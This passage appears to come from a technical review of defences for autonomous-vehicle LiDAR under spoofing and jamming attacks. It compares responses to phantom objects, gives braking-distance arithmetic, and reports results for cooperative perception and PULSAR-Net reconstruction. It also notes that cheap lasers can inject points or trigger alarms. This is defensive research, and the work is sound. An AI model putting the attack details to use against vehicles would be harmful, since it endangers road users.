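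Other LiDARs are a bigger concern for silent probes. A VLP-16 that withholds 1% of its pulses has 288 silences per frame, or about 10 million an hour. If it detected stray light during one silence in a million, it would raise about ten false alarms an hour. Requiring two hits in the same frame before raising an alarm would reduce the rate to one false alarm in about 670 hours if the hits were independent. They may not be, because a nearby LiDAR can send many pulses in a short burst, so arrival times would be better evidence than the number of hits.

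### Four possible responses

| Response | If the object is fake | If the object is real |
|---|---|---|
| Delete points | The phantom disappears | The vehicle may hit the object |
| Lower the object's confidence | Braking may be gentler or later | The vehicle may brake too late |
| Rely on other sensors | They may contradict the LiDAR | They may confirm the object, if they can detect it |
| Slow down gently | The vehicle loses a little speed | The vehicle has already begun to brake |

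Deleting single points is safest when the evidence is about those particular points, such as a missing pulse fingerprint. But it cannot repair a jammed scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* tested two standard filters that remove isolated points, and neither recovered any objects.

Lowering a suspected phantom's confidence score keeps the object in the data. A separate check would have to lower the score, because the detector's own score doesn't reliably indicate whether an object is real. Most detectors in *ATLAS* gave scores above 0.7 out of 1 to at least 20% of the phantoms they reported.

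Other sensors help only if the software gives them enough weight. *ATLAS* tested LoGoNet, a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera. LoGoNet mistook 37% of the densest stationary phantoms for real objects, more than CenterPoint did with LiDAR alone, even though the attack had not changed the camera images. Dead reckoning, the fallback in *D-SLAMSpoof*, cannot detect obstacles such as pedestrians, so the vehicle also needs a camera, a radar or data from another vehicle.

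*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the LiDAR scans of neighboring vehicles. The method correctly identified false, hidden and adversarial objects in a driving simulator, and it also estimates where the real obstacles are. It assumes an attacker can usually spoof only one vehicle at a time, and it needs another vehicle nearby with a clear view and a trustworthy connection.

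Slowing down is the only sensible response before the vehicle knows whether the object is real. Suppose a car at 60 km/h needs half a second to check an object and can brake at 7 m/s² in an emergency.

| During the half-second check | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Full braking | 20 m |
| Gentle braking at 3 m/s² | 24 m |
| No braking | 28 m |

Braking gently while checking an object adds about half as much stopping distance as checking it without braking. If the object is fake, the car has lost only about 5 km/h. In this example, the car has time to check an object more than 24 m ahead but should brake fully for a closer one, unless it already has strong evidence of an attack. An attacker could exploit this rule by placing the phantom closer, so the car still needs defenses in the sensor that stop phantoms from forming.

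### Rebuilding a jammed scene

A vehicle whose LiDAR data is full of random points still needs some view of the road to stop safely. PULSAR-Net could provide one. This neural network labels each moment of the full received waveform as background, a real echo or an attack pulse. The software then removes the attack pulses and uses the strongest remaining peak to measure distance.

The network compares signals across horizontal direction, vertical direction and time, which lets it find attack pulses that reach several receivers at once. The researchers trained it entirely on artificial waveforms, which they made by converting recorded point clouds back into pulses and adding simulated jamming.

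With five lasers measuring simultaneously, PULSAR-Net placed 86% of the points in simulated nuScenes scenes within 0.5 m of their true position, compared with about 3% without a defense. The method depends on this simultaneous sensing. With only one laser measuring at a time, it still recovered 68% of the points, but the object detectors found almost nothing.

The researchers then jammed a real LiDAR that measured with 96 lasers at once. PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. These are good results, since detectors otherwise found almost no vehicles, but PULSAR-Net still missed more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles on the move, which is too many for normal driving.

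PULSAR-Net needs a LiDAR that outputs its full waveform, and it ran at about 32 frames a second on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card. The researchers recommend running it only after a separate detector has recognized an attack. The vehicle should then slow down or drive to a safe place. PULSAR-Net might also create phantoms, and the researchers did not measure how often this happens during driving.

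### When the attacker wants the alarm

An attacker may not need a convincing phantom if the alarm itself stops the vehicle. Capraru and colleagues found that about ten injected points could make a defense against hiding attacks report hidden objects that did not exist. Hau and colleagues had already described the opposite attack, in which fake points behind a real car make the car look like a phantom. A silent probe would be even easier to trigger, because a laser firing rapidly at random needs no synchronization.

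If every alarm made the vehicle pull over, an attacker could stop traffic with a cheap laser as effectively as with a phantom wall. To limit the disruption, the vehicle could treat only the LiDAR data from the affected direction as unreliable, slow down while other sensors check that area, and return to normal when the signs of an attack end. It would still have to stop if jamming left too little of the road visible, so an attacker with a strong enough laser can cause a delay even when the defense works.
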